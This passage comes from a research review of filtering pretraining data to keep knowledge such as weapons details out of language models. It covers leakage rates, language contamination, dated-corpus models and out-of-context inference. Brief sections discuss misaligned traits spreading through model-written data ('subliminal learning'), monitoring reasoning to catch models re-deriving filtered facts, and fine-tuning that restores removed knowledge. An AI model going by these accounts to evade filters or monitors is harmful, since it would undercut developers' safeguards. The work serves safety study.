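But the sizes of the terms can be very different. Suppose the retained text includes a huge number that is the product of two primes, and a deleted document lists the primes. The number determines its factors, so in the ordinary sense deleting the document removed no information. But a reader who cannot factor the number has lost all access to the primes. Much technical knowledge may be a little like this, because it follows in principle from textbook facts but took experts years to work out. Filtering can therefore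 do much more good than the ordinary decomposition implies.

This protection depends on what the reader can compute. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Decrypting a message increases it, and a model might also increase it by reasoning at length about what it has learned. Enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ can lower the remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(K \mid R)$ but never raise it, so a filter that works for a small model may not work for a large one. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a big model might guess the filtered facts anyway, and that a developer has to succeed on the first try because experiments on smaller models are not perfectly informative.

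Xu and colleagues found a version of this problem in fairness research. Some methods transform a dataset so that a neural network can no longer predict a sensitive attribute from it. On three commonly used fairness datasets, these methods worked well against the kind of network they had trained against, but other kinds of network could still extract the attribute.

The theory applies only loosely to a training corpus, because its prediction rules are fitted to many examples, while a developer has one corpus and one set of facts to hide. The set $\mathcal{V}$ would have to represent every training run that someone could afford. Nobody can calculate $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to K)$ for such a set, so developers can only find out whether filtering hides the facts by training filtered models and testing them.

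The best evidence so far that models do not automatically reconstruct a missing subject comes from Rathi, who removed medicine from the training text while trying to keep biology. The filter mattered more as the models grew, whereas it should have mattered less if larger models could easily rebuild medicine from what remained. When the filter removed individual tokens, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When it removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. However, 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and filtered models could fall further behind unfiltered ones while still getting better at medicine.

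### What training rewards

The bank's model and a language model differ most in what their training rewards. Reconstructing race makes the bank's predictions more accurate. A language model learns to predict the retained text, so reconstructing removed knowledge helps only if it makes that text easier to predict. The knowledge would have helped most in predicting the passages that state it, and the filter has deleted those.

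One can put a number on the reward. Let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be the retained documents, and compare two ideal predictors that read each document separately and differ only in whether they know $K$. On average, knowing $K$ saves $I(K; d_i)$ bits in predicting document $i$, so the total saving is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(K; d_i).$$

The reward for learning $K$ grows with the number of documents $K$ bears on, even if each one gives only weak evidence about $K$. This result does not appear in any of the papers, but it follows from the definition of mutual information.

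The reward for learning a general regularity can be very large. For example, the fact that heat kills most bacteria affects what people write about cooking, canning, hospital laundry and drinking water. If knowing it saved a hundredth of a bit in each of ten million documents, the total would be 100,000 bits. A model would probably learn this fact even if a filter had removed every sentence that states it. An arbitrary laboratory detail is different, such as that one group's procedure fails unless the sample rests for eleven minutes. If the filter removes the only paper that reports this and nothing else in the training data depends on it, the model has no source for the detail and guessing it correctly saves no bits.

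Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that training a model to predict can reward it for working out hidden inputs. They compare the task to a murder mystery. The author can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to infer it from the clues. In their experiments, a program generated a random input, computed an output from it and hid part of the input. A language model then had to predict the output from the rest.

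In the easy version, the input was a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, and the output was a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the table. When part of the table was hidden, the model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence as it went along, which the program that generated the data never had to do. The model's predictions became about as good as theory allows.

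In the hard version, the input was a string of 32 bits and the output came from four steps of "rule 30", a simple procedure that is easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. The model could still approach the best possible score, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. We would expect this if the model were effectively trying every possibility, because each extra hidden bit would then double the work.

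So a model can learn to reconstruct what is missing, though the difficulty ranges from modest to prohibitive. But Finzi and colleagues designed the data so that the hidden input always affected the text the model had to predict. The formal setup in *Connecting the Dots* also ensures that inferring the hidden fact helps with prediction, because it draws every training document from a process that depends on that fact. The models in that paper could infer, for example, which city a label stood for from the city's distances to others. Even so, the paper calls this ability unreliable and leaves open how much it matters in practice. An ordinary corpus may not contain thousands of documents that bear on the one fact a developer cares about.

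A model may have a reason to infer missing information when someone uses it, even if it had none during training. In the example of the eight temperatures, training on the textbook rewards a model for learning chemistry, not for working out the temperature for one particular procedure. But when a user asks about that procedure, the model can apply the chemistry and rule out four of the eight. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* distinguishes between information that is very hard to rediscover and information that an AI could probably rediscover with enough thinking time, and expects the second kind to become more common as AIs improve. It still favours removing this second kind, provided that developers monitor models' written reasoning, because a model that has to derive a fact, rather than recall it, is likely to leave visible evidence there.

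### Four routes by which influence survives

Researchers mostly study the following routes separately, and they call for different remedies.

A filter may miss text that states the knowledge outright. The bank would have the same problem if it deleted the race column but overlooked a copy under another name. Such leakage is common. *DETER* (2026), which removed medical text, reports that its classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus at the threshold with the highest F1 score, so the experiment used a stricter one. Citing *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), it adds that a model improves quickly on the removed subject when even a few documents pass the filter. Rathi recalls that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them. A model that knows a little about a filtered subject may therefore have learned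 it from text the filter missed, rather than inferred it from the other documents.

A model can infer removed information from the documents that remain, which is the true counterpart of redundant encoding. A better detector of explicit statements will not stop this, because the evidence is in documents that are individually harmless. The developer would have to delete some of those documents too, even though they belong to the retain domain.

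**Hidden traces in model-written data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In the bank example, the equivalent would be a column of old credit scores from a model that had used race. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, and a filter that searches for text about a particular subject could not detect it in such data.

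*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but other work suggests that it is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In one test, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. Only 12.9% did when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead. They could not check how OpenAI fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

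According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect also seems to require the teacher and student models to start from the same weights, because the student has to trace the patterns in the numbers back to the same internal cause. When *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeated the process over generations of models, the traits mostly faded or held steady.

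For dangerous knowledge, this is probably the least important of the four routes. Judging by these findings, it should have little or no effect in pretraining, which starts from new weights and adjusts all of them. The traits were also simple, which Cloud and colleagues consider a limitation, according to Nature Asia's summary of the published version of their work. A working laboratory procedure takes many more bits to specify than a favourite animal, which takes only a few.

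**Relearning.** Here the information comes from outside, when someone fine-tunes the finished model on new text $N$. The information the model can then hold about $K$ depends on $I(K; R, N)$, which may be as large as if the developer had never filtered. Pasting a document into a prompt has much the same effect without any training. A filter cannot prevent relearning, but it can increase the amount of fine-tuning needed. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with the existing safeguards they tested. The amount needed also depends on the retained text, even where that text reveals nothing about $K$ itself. A model trained on general virology has less left to learn from a specialised paper, so deleting more of the surrounding subject should slow relearning,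 but it would also make the model less useful to biologists.

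## What filters miss

Even a very good filter allows some leakage, but what this does to a particular fact depends on how many documents state it.

Suppose a filter catches each document it should remove with probability $r$, its recall, independently of the others. If $n$ documents state a fact, an average of $n(1-r)$ remain, and the probability that none remains is $r^n$. At 99% recall, a common fact stated in 1,000 documents remains in about 10 of them, and the chance of removing all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A fact stated in only three documents has a $0.99^3$, or 97%, chance of being removed completely.

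| Recall | Copies left of a fact stated 1,000 times | Chance of removing all 3 copies of a rare fact | Copies at which a leak becomes likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 97% | 69 |
| 95% | 50 | 86% | 14 |
| 85% | 150 | 61% | 5 |

The last row is realistic, since it matches the medical classifier in *DETER* at the threshold with the highest F1 score.

This is fairly good news for filtering dangerous knowledge, because the details someone needs to build a weapon, beyond what textbooks cover, are probably rare in public text. But if a whole field has 1,000 rare facts with three copies each, a filter with 99% recall leaves at least one copy of about 30 of them. Someone who needs ten particular facts is still very unlikely to find that all ten survived.

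In practice, a filter's misses are correlated. A classifier that handles scanned tables or slang badly will tend to miss every document of that kind, and if the three copies of a rare fact are reposts of one page, it will catch all of them or none. In that extreme case, the chance of removing every copy rises slightly, from 97% to 99%, but the chance that all three survive rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. Every copy of dangerous material that circulates in an unusual form could therefore survive, even if the filter's average recall is high.

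### Foreign languages in English corpora

Developers first saw leakage on a large scale when they filtered text by language. OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the 40 gigabytes of text on which it trained GPT-2 in 2019. A language detector later found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 could still translate French into English with a score of 11.5 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. The leaked French thus gave GPT-2 a partial ability to translate, which worked best when its excellent English could make up for its limited French.

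Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six corpora that developers had used as English text. They found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each, less than 1% of the text. That share is within the error rate of good language classifiers. Even C4, a web corpus whose makers had used a classifier to exclude other languages, contained a good deal of non-English text.

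They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus by hand. In one collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were plain English. Flagged English lines tended to be short or non-standard, such as a line of dialogue in dialect about buzzards circling over the trees. A stricter filter would have removed more French, but also some English dialect. Filtering out weapons material involves the same trade-off with ordinary biology.

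The leaked text seems to have improved performance in other languages. RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, was better at labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in languages that had leaked more into its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67 depending on model size. A language's similarity to English was a weaker predictor. For T5, another English model, the correlation was only 0.13, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute largely to a vocabulary that could not represent many scripts. These correlations don't establish that the leaked text caused the improvement. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining on text that contains only English to test this, but doubt that anyone could assemble such a corpus at scale.

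In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language. They also trained versions without the documents that mixed the two languages, which made up about 2% of the corpus. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without mixed documents mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, its translations were vaguer, using "family" in place of "kids".

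Nearly all of this loss came from a small part of the deleted text. Only 14% of the mixed documents, or about 0.3% of the corpus, contained passages alongside their translations. Restoring these alone brought the score back to 20.2, while restoring documents that merely switched between languages, which were five times as common, brought it to 12.4. A filter for translation ability could therefore have a recall of 99.7% over the whole corpus and still fail if the 0.3% it missed were the documents with translations.

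Other abilities hardly depended on the mixed documents. Scores on understanding and reasoning tests changed by at most 4%, and the score did not fall on one of two tests that asked questions in one language about a text in the other. Shao and colleagues also found that, in the models' internal representations, sentences with the same meaning in two languages still lay close together, but individual words matched less well. The models learned the precise correspondences between words from explicit translations and the broader ones from separate texts in each language.

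*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) makes a stronger case that leakage is not the full explanation, by comparing models that each learned from a corpus in a single language. An audit of 5,000 lines from each corpus found that at most 0.1% were English in the nine main languages. In a corpus of 1,000 megabytes, that is about 1 megabyte, less than the smallest amount of text for which the study measures any alignment between languages. The study therefore concludes that stray English does not explain the models' shared structure. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a megabyte of English that may teach a model very little on its own can have far more effect than its size suggests when it appears beside its translation, as Shao and colleagues found.

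### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Documents containing dangerous knowledge are harder to recognise than documents in French. To remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen and colleagues tried six ways of scoring documents. The most expensive gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and asked it to flag whatever matched. Another fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples. A third trained or prompted a "canary" model with weapons material and flagged documents whose text this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Cheaper methods counted words and word pairs, or searched for names on a list.

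The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On these documents, Sonnet with the written description had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

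Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model. They tested it alone, with Sonnet as a second step, and with the list of names. For each setup, they trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents.

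The small model alone did best. At the chosen threshold, the WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, two thirds of what it was without filtering. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, the share of answers it knew fell from about 12% to about 8%.

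The two-step filter, which added Sonnet, did worse than no filtering, slightly raising the WMDP score, even though Sonnet had come first on the test documents. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written description may capture harm less well than labelled examples do. Both explanations are plausible. A model's answer to an exam question is short and on topic, while a real document may mention a dangerous technique in one paragraph of a long paper on something else.

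An F1 score of 0.94 on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how much the filter missed in the corpus. The researchers also read samples of the documents it flagged and found them correctly flagged, but this only checks for false alarms. To find misses, they would have had to read documents the filter let through, almost all of which are harmless. If one in 100,000 were harmful, someone would have to read 100,000 documents, on average, to find one miss.

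Missed text is the obvious candidate for explaining the remaining 5.8 points, but the model could also have inferred answers from ordinary chemistry and biology, or picked the likeliest-looking option without knowing anything about the subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) give a clear example of the last possibility in *Reading or Remembering*. They gave models a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011 could not have read the answers for 2012 to 2024, yet it scored an AUC of 0.60 on them, where guessing gives 0.5. It had apparently learned general expectations about dates and periods that happened to help.

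Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the right baseline is the score of models that cannot know the answers, not chance. Applying this baseline to Anthropic's result could make the filter look more effective. For example, if both models gained two points by guessing better than chance, then the points due to real knowledge fell from 6.7 to 3.8, a reduction of 43% instead of 33%.

The study cannot show whether the filtered model's correct answers came from documents the filter missed or from inference. A stricter threshold would not settle this, because it would delete some of the missed documents together with the general biology that makes inference possible. Chen and colleagues propose future work with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributes to a given answer. Applying them to the questions the filtered model still got right might show whether those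 answers drew on weapons documents or on textbooks.

### Deliberately wrong labels

Causing misses on purpose is a cleaner way to measure their effect. Rathi, who filtered medical tokens out of a corpus while trying to keep biology, randomly flipped some of the best classifier's labels from medical to harmless or the reverse. Rathi then trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level.

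If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and each label flips with probability $q$, the final error rate is

$$1 - a(1-q) - q(1-a),$$

because a label ends up right if it was right and stayed put, or was wrong and flipped. The classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so it was wrong on 11% of tokens even before any flipping. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

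Small increases of this kind made the filter much less effective, as measured by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Effectiveness fell fastest at first and levelled off once the labels were poor. Slightly improving a fairly good classifier may therefore help more than improving a bad one.

Two features of the experiment limit what a developer can conclude from it. Its errors are random, like those in the recall arithmetic, so they return a little of every medical topic to the corpus. A real classifier's errors would probably be concentrated in certain topics or styles, with none in others. The "correct" labels, which came from an automatic procedure that read another language model's internal activations, were also noisy, so some of the 11% may be cases where the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

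A developer with an imperfect classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes more of everything. In terms of the table above, raising recall from 95% to 99% cuts the remaining copies of a common fact from 50 to 10. Rathi trained further models at a range of thresholds and found that wider filters recovered some of the lost effect. The reasoning is that a wide filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from that part. But the wider filters also made the models worse at everything else. The experiment varied the threshold of only the best classifier, so it doesn't directly test the paper's broader claim that a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computing power.

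The classifier's training also affects how well it works with poor labels. Classifiers that judge single tokens did nearly as well when trained on labels for whole documents or sentences. When a larger classifier learned from the mistakes of a smaller one, it outperformed the smaller one if both judged tokens, but not if both judged documents. This is useful for filtering weapons knowledge, since hardly anyone has detailed labels for it.

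A classifier flags text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that gives a model an ability, and some of that text may not appear to be about the subject at all. A better or wider classifier does not fix this mismatch. Rathi also warns that filtering might stop improving with scale, since very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

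### Models that stop at a date

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year, partly as a tool for historians and partly to test what a model can work out about a future it has not read about. These models are a good test of filtering because nobody disputes what belongs in the forget domain. The filter's criterion, the date of publication, also seems exact, whereas deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement.

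In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and used a classifier to search each document for anachronistic phrases. Yet when asked who was US president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three pieces of New Deal legislation, with some of the dates wrong. A well-read observer in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but could not have guessed the names of the acts. The model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

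Levine and colleagues identify two ways later text can get past a date filter. Some modern documents are misdated, and some old ones come with modern introductions or footnotes. Digitisation can also add later text. Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes many errors, but newer systems built on AI models sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page.

The 1913 model, TypewriterLM, had a subtler problem with misdated texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained it on 54 billion tokens, almost all from Harvard Library's digitised books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. But the catalogue often dates a journal or series by the year it began, so later volumes could get through. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918,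 and the model gave 1918 as the year of the founding. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, likely because the training data included later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

Such errors take a lot of work to find. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes an audit of Polish publications from 1800 to 1918, carried out before training. The name "hitler" appeared in 331 documents. Thirteen scans came from an online lending collection of modern editions, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. The obvious search terms also produced false alarms: "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, "1968" was the end date of a loan from 1908, and "1989" was a software misreading of the year 1289 in an encyclopedia.

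The audit removed 3,733 of about 298,000 documents, including some duplicates. Afterwards no document contained "hitler", because the rule deleted every document that did. Counting the filter's own search terms therefore cannot measure what it missed. A separate check of library records found misses. One source had classified works by the period of the original, so translations of Proust from the late 1930s had passed as older literature. Kocur estimates that later text from this source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final corpus.

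Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B as a family of models built by economic historians, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text. Its developers discard documents with doubtful dates, and if a document has several possible dates, they use the latest. Using the latest date would catch a late volume of an old series only if the catalogue also records the later date. The developers also check during training that the model learns facts from before its cutoff and not from after it. Luo and colleagues did not include Ranke-4B in their tests, so its leakage is hard to compare with that of the other models.

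### Detecting later knowledge

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with 1,744 historical events that a modern model could identify. They described each event to a model and asked it to explain the event and give the year. To pass the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and add something correct that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year. No model passed the strict standard on more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff, or the relaxed one on more than 0.9%.

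These excellent-looking figures need comparing with how much the models knew about events before their cutoffs. The better of the two TypewriterLM versions that could answer questions met the strict standard on only 6.2% of events before 1913, and Talkie met it on 34.5% of events before its cutoff. If a model can't recall most of the text it was meant to read, the test will also miss most of what it learned from text that got past the filter. Talkie scored 0.0% on later events by the strict standard, even though its developers had already documented its knowledge of the New Deal. A broad survey of famous events can easily miss knowledge that comes from a few stray volumes.

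A second test measures how hard it is for a model to predict a description of an event, in bits per byte of text. For TypewriterLM, the average was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For talkie, it rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern model showed no such rise across the same decades. Similarly, Kocur's largest model was much worse at predicting words that came into use after 1918 than words from its own period, while modern Polish models were not. These results are good evidence that the date filters removed most later knowledge, but they cannot rule out leaks, because a handful of leaked words or events would barely change an average over thousands.

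The usual tests of whether a model has read a particular document are not much help here, because Arunkumar and colleagues found that their scores mainly reflect the document's period and type. They got a firmer answer for OLMo 2, an open model, by searching its training corpus for exact passages from the US central bank's policy documents. The latest passages they found dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Luo and colleagues also searched the training corpus to trace their leaks. Developers who keep and index their training data can search it for dangerous knowledge in the same way, but outsiders usually cannot.

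### What the dated models could work out

These models show little sign of having inferred later history. Talkie's surprisal for events rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Its failure to recall later events under the strict standard is expected for arbitrary facts such as the year of a treaty, which nobody could derive from older books.

Scientific discoveries would be a fairer test, since some of them follow from what people already knew. Levine and colleagues suggest asking whether a model with an earlier cutoff could arrive at the helicopter, patented in 1935, or Alan Turing's theory of computation from 1936. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity. Levine and colleagues don't report results for these tests.

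They tested programming with Python, which appeared decades after 1930, by showing the models a few short programs and asking for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The dated models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the model had to learn Python itself from the examples in the prompt.

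Talkie's general weakness could explain some of these failures. Errors in the scanned text slow learning considerably. In one comparison, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also scores lower on knowledge tests than a twin trained on modern web text, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes only about half of the gap. A stronger model with the same cutoff might infer more, and Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

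## Inferring excluded knowledge from the text that remains

The models trained on old books showed little sign of inferring later history, but most of that history was arbitrary and the models were weak. Other experiments test inference more directly. Some researchers plant clues to a hidden fact in the training data and ask the model for the fact. Others delete one pattern from a corpus, leave related patterns in place, and check whether a model trained on the rest still learns the deleted one.

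### Clues scattered over many documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on documents that each held a small clue. They then asked for the hidden fact in ways that the training data never had. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and had none of the clues in the prompt, so a right answer required out-of-context reasoning. The five tasks hid different kinds of fact:

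| Task | What one document gives | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from "City 50337" to a known city | The city is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of one flip | The coin's bias, 70% or 80% | Low accuracy, but sensitive to the difference |
| Functions | One input and its output | The definition, such as $x + 14$ | Defined most of the simple functions |
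| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether four to six hidden bits add up to an odd or even number | The value of each bit | Gave the right value a probability of 80% |

The locations task used number labels for five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each. The researchers gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the hidden city's location, and added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance. A single distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so locating it takes several. GPT-3.5 could name the cities and also pick out a typical local food, giving the correct option out of five a probability of 57% even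 when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

The parity task is an experimental version of the two switches described earlier. Most of its training documents give no information about any single bit, but the model recovered the bits by combining many documents. The coins task shows how many documents a model can combine. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document reported only one. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a model's answers which coin it had trained on. A filter that judges documents one at a time could not have prevented the models from learning this information.

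The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. This comparison favours fine-tuning, which used as many as 32,000 relevant documents, and the researchers did not let the prompted model reason in writing about the documents. Still, going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped. If the fine-tuned models had merely memorised the clues and combined them when asked, a model with the clues in its prompt should have performed similarly. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the facts during training.

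Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that later open-weight models could form an internal representation of a new pattern from a prompt but struggled to apply it. Even the best closed reasoning models they tested did not use such patterns reliably.

### Where the inference failed

The failures in *Connecting the Dots* are rather erratic. GPT-3.5 could state the function $x - 1$ about 65% of the time but showed no ability to state $x + 5$, often giving $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. It had apparently learned that the function added a small number, but not which one. On questions that required applying one inferred function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

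When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Its training data contained far more about Istanbul, and this outweighed the evidence. The researchers therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment. Dangerous details are at least as obscure as Ankara, because few documents mention them and a filter removes most of those.

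A filtered model would also face a harder problem than identifying Paris. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. A model never trained on text about Paris might estimate the coordinates of City 50337, but it could not supply the city's name or say what people eat there. A second set of functions with large constants, such as $x + 883$, was the closest the experiment came to having the model build something unfamiliar. The model learned these too, presumably by combining addition with a number, both of which it had already learned.

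GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, which suggests that the ability grows with scale. But on the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion-parameter version at stating the hidden bits, though worse at using them in some other calculations. The paper concludes that the models of 2024 were unlikely to be able to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. It adds that ordinary training text could make inference harder because it contains so much irrelevant material, or easier because it is so varied.

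Later work extended the finding to models' own behaviour. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that was trained to make risky financial choices and then described itself as "risk-loving", although its training data never mentioned risk. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also reviews experiments in which models learned more from sources that had been reliable in training than from unreliable ones. A model may therefore learn more from a hint in a good textbook than from the same hint in a forum post, which is a problem for developers who want to keep textbooks in the training data.

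### Deleting a grammatical construction

Fine-tuning on thousands of clues to one fact is unlike training on an ordinary corpus. The closest controlled pretraining experiments come from linguistics, where researchers test whether a model can learn a rule of grammar without reading any examples of it.

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted the 2,448 sentences containing this construction, 0.02% of the total, from a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as many as a person hears while growing up. They trained small models from scratch with and without those sentences, adding other text to the filtered corpus so that both kinds of model trained on the same amount.

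The test had 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable, none of them in the training text. A model passed an example only if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score was the phrase's probability, adjusted for how common its words are. A model that chose at random in each comparison would pass $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the examples. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70%, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Deleting every known example therefore removed only about a third of the margin above chance.

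The models may have learned from examples that the filter missed. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, their search had caught 17 of 18 examples, which suggests that about 140 remained in the filtered corpus. To find out how much models could learn from so few, they replaced 300 of the original examples with an ungrammatical word order and trained new models. The results hardly changed, so the models had learned little from the 300 planted examples. In another version, the researchers replaced all the examples with an order like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed 37% of the tests for that order and 43% of the tests for the real construction, which they had not seen in training.

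Something in the rest of English evidently supports the real construction. Misra and Mahowald looked for it by deleting one related pattern at a time:

- Phrases like "a few days" also put "a" before a plural noun.
- In sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", a plural amount takes a singular verb.
- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful".
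- "The beautiful five days" has the same word order as the deleted construction, with "the" in place of "a".

The first three mattered. For example, models trained without sentences that treat plural amounts as singular gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Deleting equally many random sentences did not reproduce these losses. But deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing construction, had almost no effect. A developer who tried to remove the proxies by deleting whatever looked most like the excluded text would have deleted the wrong sentences.

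The related patterns mattered much less when the models also had real examples. This fits the idea that a model falls back on indirect evidence when it lacks direct evidence, so tests on an unfiltered model could easily miss the proxies that a filtered model would use.

### Finding the indirect evidence

A result from one unusual construction might not hold for others. Patil and colleagues (2024) tested 15 grammatical phenomena with the same general method, which they call filtered corpus training. They deleted the direct examples of one phenomenon at a time from a collection of Wikipedia text, and the losses in accuracy were generally modest. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes the experiments as a chapter, concludes that the models' success cannot come from memorisation alone. At this small scale, transformers, the design behind current language models, predicted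 text better than an older design called the LSTM but were no better at generalising to the deleted phenomena.

These experiments showed that indirect evidence existed, but not where it was. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it with influence functions, the technique that Chen and colleagues suggest for tracing weapons knowledge. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which a model's error on a test of one phenomenon would have changed if sentence $i$ had been missing from its $N$ training sentences. It is approximately

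$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{u^{\top} H^{-1} v_i}{N}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient of the model's error on sentence $i$, meaning how that error changes as each weight changes, and $u$ is the corresponding gradient for the test. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around the trained weights. Roughly, a sentence has a large influence if the weight changes that make it more predictable also improve the test score. Training a new model without each sentence in turn would measure influence more directly, but it would take far too much computation.

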